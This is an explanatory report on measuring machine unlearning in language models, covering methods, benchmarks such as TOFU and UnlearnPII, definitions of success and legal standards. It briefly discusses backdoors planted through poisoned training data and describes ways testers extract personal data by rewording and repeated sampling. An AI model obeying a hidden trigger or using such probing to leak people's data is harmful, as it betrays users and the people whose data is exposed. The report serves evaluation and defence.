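# Measuring unlearning of personal data, copyrighted text, toxicity and backdoors in language models

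## What is machine unlearning, and how is it usually tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified data, outputs or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. This report covers large language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training texts well. Most of what a model learns is general, such as grammar or facts that thousands of documents repeat. But it can also memorize a particular passage, so that when given the opening it reproduces the rest word for word. Nobody can simply delete the passage, because no single parameter holds it.

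Requests to remove something from a language model can concern personal data, copyrighted text, toxicity or backdoors. A woman might want a developer to delete her phone number, which the model gives out when someone types her name. A music publisher might want the model to stop reciting a song, and a company that runs a chatbot might want it to stop producing slurs. A security team might discover that someone slipped documents into the training data that make the model obey a hidden trigger phrase, and want it to stop obeying. The request about the phone number has the clearest legal basis, because Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand erasure of their personal data under certain conditions (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Researchers have mostly studied the four targets separately. Each study tabulated in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning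 for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests its own target with its own prompts, and *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) still uses separate settings for personal information, copyrighted text and poisoned training data.

The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose. For the phone number, that might be every training document in which the number appears. The retain set contains examples of what the model should not lose. In the textbook definition, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) follows, the retain set is all the rest of the training data, though in practice a modest sample has to stand in for it. Under the same definition, unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like a second model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. This second model is called the retrained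 reference, and researchers dispute how far it can serve as the standard for all four targets.

Retraining a large model without the unwanted data means repeating the whole training run for each new deletion request. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors cannot see proprietary training data, so they could not build this retrained reference even if they had the money. The survey also describes a compromise, in which a developer splits the training data into parts, saves copies of the model during training, and later restarts from a copy that was never trained on the unwanted text. This guarantees that the text's influence is removed, but it takes a lot of storage and cannot help a model that has already been trained without these preparations.

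### How the common methods work

Most methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on a small amount of chosen text. Training always works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, give the general form for unlearning:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

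The forget loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so it rises if the model gets worse on that data. The weight λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If λ is zero, nothing in the objective preserves the model's performance on other data. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of each token in the forget set instead of raising it. If p is the probability the model gives to an answer it should forget, the forget loss is log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. The method therefore keeps changing the model to suppress answers it has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues call the result "catastrophic collapse". In their runs, the model soon lost all general ability and produced gibberish.

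Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (**NPO**) to address the collapse caused by gradient ascent. NPO compares p with q, the probability that the model gave to the same answer before unlearning. Its forget loss is (2/β) × log(1 + (p/q)^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses, and it cannot go below zero. The gradient of this loss on each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + q^β). At the start p equals q, so the multiplier is 1. With β at 1, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, and further training on that example has almost no effect. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. This slows the collapse but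 does not rule it out. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran NPO for longer on a benchmark of news and books, and the model still broke down.

**SimNPO** drops NPO's comparison with the original model. Fan and colleagues noticed that NPO measures progress by distance from a starting point that differs between examples. As a result, it suppresses answers the model had barely learned far more than necessary, and memorized answers too little. SimNPO instead uses the model's current probability for the answer, averaged over the answer's length in tokens. This suppresses short answers, which NPO handles badly, more strongly early on.

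**UNDIAL** trains the model to match a fixed set of altered predictions. At each position in the forget set, the method takes the original model's scores for all possible next tokens and subtracts a set amount from the score of the token to be forgotten. In a memorized passage that token normally ranks first, so a large enough subtraction moves the second-ranked token above it. Because the targets are fixed, training has a definite end point. Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a small model with 125 million parameters, using passages it was known to have memorized. Tripling UNDIAL's strength from 10 to 30 barely changed either the overlap with the memorized text or the quality of the model's free writing, whereas gradient ascent at its strongest setting made the model repeat itself almost constantly. UNDIAL still lowered the writing-quality score, from 0.72 before unlearning to about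 0.45 at those strengths.

**RMU**, or representation misdirection for unlearning, targets a model's internal representations rather than its output probabilities. Each layer of a model turns every token in a text into a long list of numbers, the token's internal representation. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, all forget-set tokens end up near a single random vector, while retain-set tokens keep the representations they had in the original model. Shkabrii and colleagues give the example of an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother developed games. If RMU fully succeeds, the later layers receive the same vector for both parents, so the model can only give the same answer for both, or none. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced this line of work for knowledge useful in building weapons, where the main concern is preventing the model from giving the answer.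 Ren and colleagues accordingly class RMU as a method that aims to suppress information. They class gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim to remove it, though they doubt that these two always do.

### TOFU, the standard test

Testing whether unlearning works requires knowing exactly what a model learned only from the forget set. This is nearly impossible with ordinary training data, since facts about a real person may appear in dozens of documents. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using invented people. Its dataset, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by the language model GPT-4. In the first attempt, GPT-4 chose the details itself and, because of habits from its own training, gave most of the authors birth dates in the 1970s and often used words like "echoes", "shadows"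 and "tides" in their book titles. The researchers then fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs in advance, so that the material would draw less on what models already know.

The test itself has four steps:

1. Take an existing language model, such as Meta's Llama-2-7B, and fine-tune it on all 200 authors until it answers questions about them.
2. Name 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent) as the forget set and apply an unlearning method.
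3. Take the original language model again and fine-tune it only on the remaining authors. This is the retrained reference.
4. Compare the two.

The third step makes TOFU practical. Because the invented authors appear nowhere in the original training data, producing a reference model that was not trained on them requires only a short round of fine-tuning, without repeating the original training. TOFU became the usual first test for a new method. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, count it among the three most cited and used unlearning benchmarks, and Shkabrii and colleagues still used it in November 2026.

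The simplest way to compare is to ask a question and measure how much of the correct answer the model gives. ROUGE is a family of scores for how many words or word sequences an output shares with a reference text. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Suppose the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, even though the genre, the one fact that mattered, is wrong.

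Unlearning should therefore aim for the retrained reference's score, not for zero. In Fan and colleagues' run with 5 per cent of the authors to forget, the model scored 0.96 on those authors before unlearning, and the reference, retrained without them, scored 0.39. The reference had learned the usual form of such answers from the other authors and guessed the rest. A score far below the reference is a bad sign, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) attributes such scores among several methods to mostly nonsensical output.

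Maini and colleagues devised the truth ratio to test whether a model still favors the correct answer, beyond whether it reproduces the exact wording. For each question, they divide the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the correct one. The wrong answers have the same format as the paraphrase, and each probability is adjusted for length. A low ratio means that the model still finds the correct answer more probable than the wrong ones, even if it no longer outputs it. They compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, for both the unlearned model and the retrained reference, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The p-value of that test is TOFU's forget quality. A value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence that the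 two models differ. A value near 1 means only that the test found no difference, and it may miss one when the forget set covers two authors and so has just 40 questions.

Membership inference instead tests whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. If the loss is much lower than on comparable unseen texts, the model probably trained on that text. More refined versions use only the least likely tokens, or adjust for how repetitive the text is. To test unlearning, the tester measures how well such a score separates the forget set from unseen text, and compares the result with that of the retrained reference. MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, reports the difference as a number for which zero is ideal. On the news articles, Fan and colleagues measured about −99 before unlearning and +109 after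 NPO. The positive figure means that NPO overshot, leaving the model worse at predicting the forgotten articles than articles it had never seen, which is itself a clue that someone tried to remove them. Maini and colleagues considered a more thorough membership test from a 2023 competition but rejected it because it required more than 500 copies of the model.

Utility scores are needed to catch a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, because none of these measures would. TOFU tests the unlearned model on the invented authors it should still remember, on real authors and on general facts, three sets of questions increasingly distant from the forget set. For each set, it measures ROUGE, the probability of the right answer and a version of the truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, an average that drops to nearly zero if any one of them does.

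The early results were poor. Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two variants that add a retain loss, and training the model to say it did not know. With two authors to forget, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, the models that came close to the reference were unusable. When asked about an author's future plans, one unlearned model gave an answer that ended in "running running running". In one run, scores fell steeply for the retained invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for general facts.

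NPO changed the picture within months, and SimNPO improved on it. These are Fan and colleagues' figures for forgetting ten authors with a version of Llama-2-7B:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
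| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO nearly matches the reference on the two headline scores, but its answers about authors it was supposed to keep overlap with the truth little more than half as much as before (last column). The utility score hardly reflects this drop, partly because the scores for real authors and general facts rose slightly. Anyone who had asked for the removal of ten authors would probably count this as serious damage to the other 190. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a review by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), found that results also shift with the choice of target, retained data and recovery tests, so a good score in one set-up may be misleading about another.

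TOFU fits the phone number request best of the four, because it concerns facts about private people who rarely appear in the data. It tests answers to questions, not whether a model can still recite a song. Maini and colleagues deliberately left out what they call behaviour-level unlearning, which a request to stop producing slurs would need, because they consider making models behave well a research field of its own. TOFU also gives every method the exact forget set. Outside the benchmark, somebody has to find that set first, and Maini and colleagues name this as one of the two main difficulties of real-world unlearning, along with the unlearning itself.

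## Can one definition of success serve all four targets?

TOFU compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference because the classic definition of machine unlearning does the same. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training is partly random. The starting parameters and the order of the documents differ from run to run, so ten runs on D without F give ten slightly different models. The definition therefore compares two probability distributions, one over the models that retraining could produce and one over the models that the unlearning method could produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if the two are identical, which developers can rarely achieve for a large model. A common relaxation allows two small tolerances, ε and δ. For any set S of possible models,

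Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no result can be more than about 11 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Researchers can also compare the models' outputs on a range of prompts instead of their parameters.

A model can meet this definition and still answer questions about the forget set correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) explains why, using a memorization score from earlier work. The score is the probability that a model gets an example right with that example in its training data, minus the probability without it. A cat photograph mislabelled "chair" scores high, because a model would not give that label without having seen it in training. An example that resembles many others scores close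 to zero, because retraining without it changes almost nothing.

If a phone number appears in only one training document, a model retrained without that document probably won't produce it. But a model retrained without one abusive comment would produce slurs as readily as before, because thousands of other comments teach the same words. Under the classic definition, unlearning succeeds when the model matches one retrained without the deleted data. Leaving the model more or less unchanged would therefore satisfy a request to forget the comment, but it would not give a company the polite chatbot it wants.

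### Deletion, suppression and the removal of a behaviour

People use "unlearning" for at least three aims. Deletion means undoing the influence of particular training data, which is what the classic definition describes. Suppression means stopping the model, or the product built around it, from producing a particular output, wherever the model learned it. Removing a behaviour means ridding the model of a general tendency, such as insulting people or responding to a trigger, including in cases that are not in any forget set.

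Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate deletion from suppression. Triantafillou and colleagues separate deletion from the removal of a behaviour, and propose calling the first "untraining" and only the second "unlearning". Suppose F contains a few examples of some behaviour and F-full contains every example of it in the training data. Deletion aims for a model like one retrained without F, whereas removing the behaviour requires a model like one retrained without F-full, even though the method has only F to work from. The two aims would coincide only if F contained every example of the behaviour.

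In their survey, Triantafillou and colleagues classify requests to remove personal data and specific copyrighted texts as deletion, and erasing backdoors as removing a behaviour. They also list toxic language as a case where researchers want to remove a whole distribution of text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) divides benchmarks in a similar way. It places TOFU and the news half of MUSE close to deletion, and the weapons-knowledge benchmark WMDP with the removal of a capability. The book half of MUSE falls in between, because its memorized passages also describe a single fictional world.

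The aim of unlearning determines which tests are informative. Membership inference is suited to checking deletion but provides little information about a model's behaviour. For example, a tester may find no trace of 500 abusive comments in the forget set but still detect that the model trained on thousands of others, and the model may be as abusive as it was before unlearning.

Even the definition based on F-full has limits. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict it to behaviours that come from a well-defined part of the training data. Their example of an ability outside this scope is edge detection in images, which may come from many different examples, with no natural subset to remove. Toxicity is arguably a borderline case, since people disagree about which texts are toxic and a model can assemble an insult from harmless words. Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that researchers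 often have no access to a language model's training data, so the examples in the forget set may never have been part of it. If F was never in D, retraining on D without F gives the original model again, so a developer who does nothing passes under the classic definition.

### Text that comes back after deletion

For personal data and copyrighted text, one might hope that deletion at least brings suppression with it, since a model should not be able to recite what it never read. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by actually retraining, which few researchers can afford to do. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, at four sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. The training data was 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The experiment then had three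 steps:

1. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document, give the model the first 25, and let it choose the most probable next token 25 times. If the result matches the document exactly, add the 50-token sequence to a list. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, the list had 151,598 entries.
2. Delete the listed sequences from the training data. The weakest filter deletes only exact copies of all 50 tokens. Stronger filters also delete any 50-token window that shares a shorter run of tokens, called an n-gram, with a listed sequence. The strongest needs a match of only five tokens.
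3. Train a new model from scratch on what is left and repeat the test.

After the weakest filter, the new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word. After the five-token filter, it completed about 1 per cent, but that filter removed about 31 per cent of the training tokens, compared with about 0.05 per cent for exact filtering. Developers are unlikely to discard almost a third of their training data to answer deletion requests.

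Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling a random sample of the surviving sequences, and found near-copies of every one they looked up. Many came from templates. A genealogy site, for example, has a page for each surname with questions about the family's origin and crest, so a model trained on the page for one surname can complete the page for another. After stronger filtering, a larger share of the surviving text followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage.

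A defender of the classic definition can therefore answer that the 40 per cent shows only that the forget set was too small and should have included the near-copies. This seems largely right, but a developer who deletes every exact copy of a text, and can prove it, still cannot promise that the model will not produce that text. The remaining 1 per cent is different because there may be no source left to find, though few people are likely to want Roman numerals suppressed.

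A second experiment shows that a search for matching text can fail badly when someone tries to defeat it. Liu and colleagues took passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including a newspaper article and a company blog post. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each and fine-tuned existing models on them. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each copy, so a filter that looks for matching runs of tokens would have found nothing to delete. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to produce the undamaged passage.

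### The case against the retrained reference

Researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues object that somebody must first decide what to leave out, and that for many requests there is no right answer. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man, photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes remain. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to. The developer's choice of what to remove determines the retrained model, and therefore affects every score that measures distance from that model.

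Their second objection is that models generalize, so deleting training data cannot guarantee what a model will output. They cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a model retrained without a man's records may have learned from people like him, and may correctly infer his health if a user types in his age and address. A model might also produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like, although this is presumably rare for any particular number.

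Suppression is not deletion either. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out a phone number may need a stored copy of that number to compare against, which is a problem if the owner asked the company to erase it. Bogen and colleagues add that controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them, and that both deletion and suppression can unintentionally damage other material. They conclude that in many cases the interested parties actually want suppression, and that courts and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than expect perfect results.

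### The reply

Yoon and colleagues agree that a retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer or invent a false one, but they do not see either as a flaw in the definition. If the same fact appears in documents that nobody asked to delete, the model can legitimately retain it. The 2025 benchmark *DUSK* applies this principle by requiring a model to keep facts that several documents share, even after it unlearns one of those documents. Yoon and colleagues think a developer may legitimately want a model to withhold the answer whatever its source, but they would call that policy goal something other than unlearning, such as suppression or alignment.

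Proponents of the retrained reference mainly argue that the alternatives depend on somebody's choice of questions. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? If it must forget Stephen King, does that cover his biography, his novels, or film adaptations of them? The training data does not determine the answers, so the tester decides, and a method can then score well by refusing to answer the questions on the tester's list.

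The reference model can also reveal effects that quotation tests would miss. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on worked solutions to mathematics problems written by a competitor's model, and later has to unlearn them. If the company's model refuses to answer those problems, it passes any test based on them but keeps the general skill it gained. Only a comparison with a model that was never trained on the solutions shows how much of that skill unlearning should remove. Planted backdoors are similar because the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour, whether or not it can recite the poisoned documents.

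Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a Llama model with 8 billion parameters forget 1 per cent of TOFU. They report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so zero is ideal and −5 means a p-value of 0.00001. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like substantial progress but still fails the usual threshold. In the examples they print, however, the model gave the original answers word for word. TOFU's score uses paraphrases of the correct answers, and the method had made these less likely while hardly affecting the originals. When the original answers were used instead of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05.

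Cho and colleagues propose dropping the fixed answers. They draw 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retrained reference, and measure the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many methods with nearly ideal scores on the older tests left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

The comparison still depends partly on the tester's choices. The definition doesn't require a list of questions, but any practical test of it does, and somebody has to select them. The tester must also decide which properties of the two models to compare, and the answer can depend on that. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, examined 170 unlearned models that answer questions about images and still performed well on the retained data. Of these, 132 had moved closer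 to the reference in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. Khan and colleagues call the reference useful but "not a gold-standard oracle", partly because another valid way of training on the same retained data could have produced a different one.

Their study also shows why a reference is still useful. After shuffling the answer options in training, they tested the models on forgotten questions with the options in a new order. The unlearned models got 25 per cent right, while the retrained reference got only 6 per cent. Without the reference, the 25 per cent could be mistaken for guessing.

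The cost of retraining remains an obstacle. Yoon and colleagues suggest that developers use a substitute and state what it is, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed text entered training, or a retraining study on a smaller model. If no substitute is available, they would have the developer claim only suppression. This rule seems fair for personal data and copyrighted text. It is harder to apply to toxicity, because the developer would first have to decide which part of the internet to leave out. It works for backdoors if the developer has found all the poisoned documents, since removing only some of them before retraining can leave the backdoor in place.

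### Legal standards

European law does not clearly adopt any one of the three aims. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand erasure if, for example, they withdraw their consent or the company processed their data unlawfully. Machine learning researchers often read this as covering trained models as well as stored data, but Bogen and colleagues consider that reading open to debate. They think deletion might suffice if the complaint is about missing consent, even though the model could still infer things about the person. In a 2019 case about Google, however, the EU's Court of Justice accepted suppression. Google had to remove links from the search results it showed in EU countries, using measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

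The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the regulation, only if the likelihood of getting that data out of it is insignificant. This applies to both deliberate extraction and ordinary queries, and takes account of all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The test does not require a comparison with a retrained model.

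In copyright, two courts disagreed within a week about whether a model can contain a copy. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures used to train it. On 11 November a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It held that a language model that produced song lyrics in response to simple prompts contained reproductions of them in its parameters. Both were first-instance rulings, open to appeal, and they concerned different laws and kinds of model. The disagreement matters for choosing the aim of unlearning, because a filter that blocks the lyrics would not remove a copy held in the parameters. If there is no such copy, suppressing the output may be all that a rights holder can ask for.

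### The four targets compared

No single definition serves all four targets. When the request is to remove particular data and the developer can find all of it, the natural standard is a model retrained without that data. When someone wants an output or a behaviour to stop, the retrained model still helps interpret a score, but matching it may not be enough. The pass conditions below follow from these arguments and are not legal tests.

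| Target | What someone requests | What must disappear | What the retrained reference would do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Erase my data, or stop giving it out | The link between a person and a fact, such as a phone number | Usually fail to give the fact, unless other documents contain it or the model can infer it | For erasure, the model is no likelier to give the fact than the reference is. For a leak, determined questioning does not bring it out. |
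| Copyrighted text | Stop reproducing this work | Passages close to the original wording, with facts and ideas left intact | Perhaps still recite passages that survive in quotations or near-copies | Prompting does not bring out substantial passages, even if the reference would produce them. |
| Toxicity | Stop producing abuse | A tendency that appears in countless different sentences | Change little without a few examples; without all toxic text, depend on where the developer draws the line | Abuse becomes rare on new prompts, including provocative ones, and the model can still discuss sensitive subjects. |
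| Backdoor | Stop obeying the trigger | The connection between the trigger and the planted behaviour | Ignore the trigger if all the poisoned data is gone, but perhaps still obey it if some remains | With the trigger present, the model answers as correctly as it does without it. |

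## How can one tell that personal data no longer comes out?

Someone who asks a developer to erase a phone number wants to know whether the model can still output it. The number has one correct value, so a tester can search the model's answers for it. But the tester may miss it if the model outputs it only when the question is worded differently, or only once in a hundred answers. A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Even a model that never outputs the number can contain clear traces of it.

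### Scoring an answer

Overlap scores such as ROUGE work badly here. Suppose the reference answer is the seven-word sentence "The postcode of Angelina Miller is A1N5W3", with an invented person and postcode. The table gives the ROUGE-L recall of two possible answers.

| Model's answer | ROUGE-L recall | Does the postcode leak? |
|---|---|---|
| The postcode of Angelina Miller is K7P2T9 | 6/7 = 0.86 | No |
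| A1N5W3 | 1/7 = 0.14 | Yes |

The harmless answer scores six times as high as the leak. Exact match avoids this because it counts an answer as a leak only when the complete postcode appears somewhere in it. The tester still has to allow for differences in format, such as the space Canadians usually write in the middle of a postcode.

Exact matching can miss leaks because it counts a near miss as no leak. If a model gives a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit, a stranger has only 90 other numbers to try. Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) tried looser matching in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, but it either raised too many false alarms or gave almost the same results, so they kept exact matching.

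The earliest measures for language models scored whole passages. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, believed they were the first to unlearn specific sequences of tokens from a language model, and they used two scores:

- Memorization accuracy: show the model the true text up to each position, and count how often its top choice for the next token is correct.
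- Extraction likelihood: cut the passage at each possible point, let the model continue from there, and measure how many of the ten-token runs it writes also occur in the rest of the true passage. The score is the average over all the cuts.

A passage counted as forgotten once its memorization accuracy and extraction likelihood were no higher than the averages for 10,000 passages outside the training data. For the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, those averages were 33.3 per cent and 5.7 per cent respectively. Gradient ascent on 32 passages of 200 tokens each lowered memorization accuracy from 92.2 to 30.4 per cent and extraction likelihood from 67.6 to 1.9 per cent.

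Unseen text was a sensible substitute for a retrained reference model and required less computation. But an average over 200 tokens can be low even when the model still predicts a ten-token phone number within them. If the model predicted all ten correctly and a quarter of the rest, its memorization accuracy would be about 29 per cent, low enough to pass. Extraction likelihood could also miss a phone number shorter than ten tokens if the model had changed the words around it.

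Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, scored only the personal data in a model's answers, with a separate error function for each kind of data. Their dataset, Fake Private Information, describes 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. The researchers fine-tuned a model until it answered every question about these people correctly, then applied an unlearning method. They extracted the personal data from each new answer and calculated an error between 0 (correct) and 1.

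| Attribute | Error | Average error of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth, 1975 to 2005 | Difference in years divided by 20, at most 1 | 0.49 |
| Blood type, one of eight | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.875 |
| Postcode, three letters and three digits | Share of the six characters that are wrong | 0.93 |
| Insurance number, nine digits | Fewest single-digit changes, insertions or deletions needed to correct it, divided by 9 | below 0.90 |

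Hu and colleagues call the average error "forget quality", a name TOFU uses for an unrelated p-value. The last column follows from the error functions, assuming that every possible value is equally likely to be guessed.

A random guess at one of eight blood types is right 12.5 per cent of the time, so a model that has learned nothing about a group of people will still get some of their blood types right. A leak rate at this chance floor is no evidence of memorisation. The floor is higher for real people, because some blood types are much more common than others. A random guess at a nine-digit number is right once in a billion attempts, so a single exact match is strong evidence that the model learned the number somewhere.

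Guessing a random year from the dataset's range gives an average error of about 0.49, which is the chance floor for years of birth. After NPO, the average error was 0.55, roughly what one would expect from a model that had retained nothing about the birth years, though Hu and colleagues took it as a sign that the method had not fully erased them. Gradient ascent had a higher average error partly because it produced answers such as a long row of fives, which receive the maximum error.

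### Memory or a good guess?

A model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always produce something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only personal data that its researchers could find in the training data. They tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Its training data included the Enron emails, a collection of messages by employees of the energy company Enron that a US regulator made public. The researchers gave GPT-J 5,000 prompts consisting of a blank email header, and the replies contained 374 different addresses from the collection.

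Even when a model outputs an email address that is in its training data, it may have guessed the address. If the prompt contains a person's name and employer, the model can often assemble the address from the usual pattern of first name, last name and company. To measure how much a prompt reveals, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, divided the length of the longest run of characters it shares with the target by the length of the target. They tested mGPT, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages, prompting it with the 100 tokens that came before each item in the training data.

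The model completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1.1 per cent of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, about 0.2 per cent. The average overlap with the prompt was 0.90 for the correct email addresses and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The success rate was close to zero when the prompt revealed less than half of the address. For many of the correctly completed phone numbers, the prompt already contained almost all the digits, for example in a fax number from the same office.

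Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal data models memorize. This seems plausible for details that appeared once or twice in a huge collection of web pages, but it does not apply to models trained on the same details many times. The fine-tuned model reproduced all the random postcodes in the Fake Private Information dataset, which nobody could guess from a name.

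A model retrained without the forget set helps separate memorized data from data that can be inferred, since it was never trained on the data in that set. In the benchmark by Parii and colleagues, such a model still gave the correct personal data in 0.5 per cent of answers to direct questions, because some usernames follow from the person's name. A tester checking an erasure request should discount these answers, though they still matter to someone who wants to keep strangers from getting her address.

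### Asking in more than one way

A model can stop answering the exact questions in the forget set and still answer others. The benchmark by Parii and colleagues, UnlearnPII, covers 225 invented people and 16 kinds of general, banking and medical data. Its main score, the extraction success rate, is the share of prompts to which the model replies with the correct person's data. The prompts include the original questions, five rewordings of each, "one-hop" questions that use one detail about a person to ask for another, and inverted questions that reverse the relation, such as asking whose phone number this is. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning 20 people, in per cent:

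| Model | Direct | Reworded | One-hop | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 13.7 | 18.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| DPO with a retain loss | 25.0 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| PERMUtok | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. Rewording the question tripled its leak rate, so a test using only the original wording would have missed most of the leaks. Parii and colleagues' PERMUtok trains the model away from the answers that depend on the person's name. It matched the reference on direct questions but leaked three times as often on inverted ones. The one-hop scores come from only about 60 prompts, so 1.9 per cent is about one answer.

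PERMUtok's leak rate was zero for most kinds of data, but 9 per cent for occupations, 6.7 per cent for diseases and 6.2 per cent for treatments. Parii and colleagues suggest that such facts are harder to erase because they connect to many others. For example, a person's occupation is linked to their education and skills. Guessing could also explain part of the pattern, since there are far fewer common occupations than phone numbers, but it is a poor explanation of the 5.3 per cent rate for health insurance numbers.

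Repeating the same question matters as well. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so always gives the same answer. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so their answers vary. If each answer has a probability p of containing the phone number, the probability that at least one of k answers contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

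With p at 1 per cent, greedy decoding may well show no leak, but 64 answers will include at least one with a probability of 47 per cent. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a general measure, the expected score of the worst of k answers. With exact match as the score, it equals the formula above. To reduce noise, a tester can draw a larger number of answers n, count the number c that leak, and calculate

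1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The result is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain at least one leak. If 2 of 200 answers leak, it is 54 per cent for k = 64.

On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, leakage rose sharply for almost every existing method as more answers were sampled. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore proposed a method that repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds those that leak the most to the forget set. On TOFU, this kept leakage close to zero even over 128 answers.

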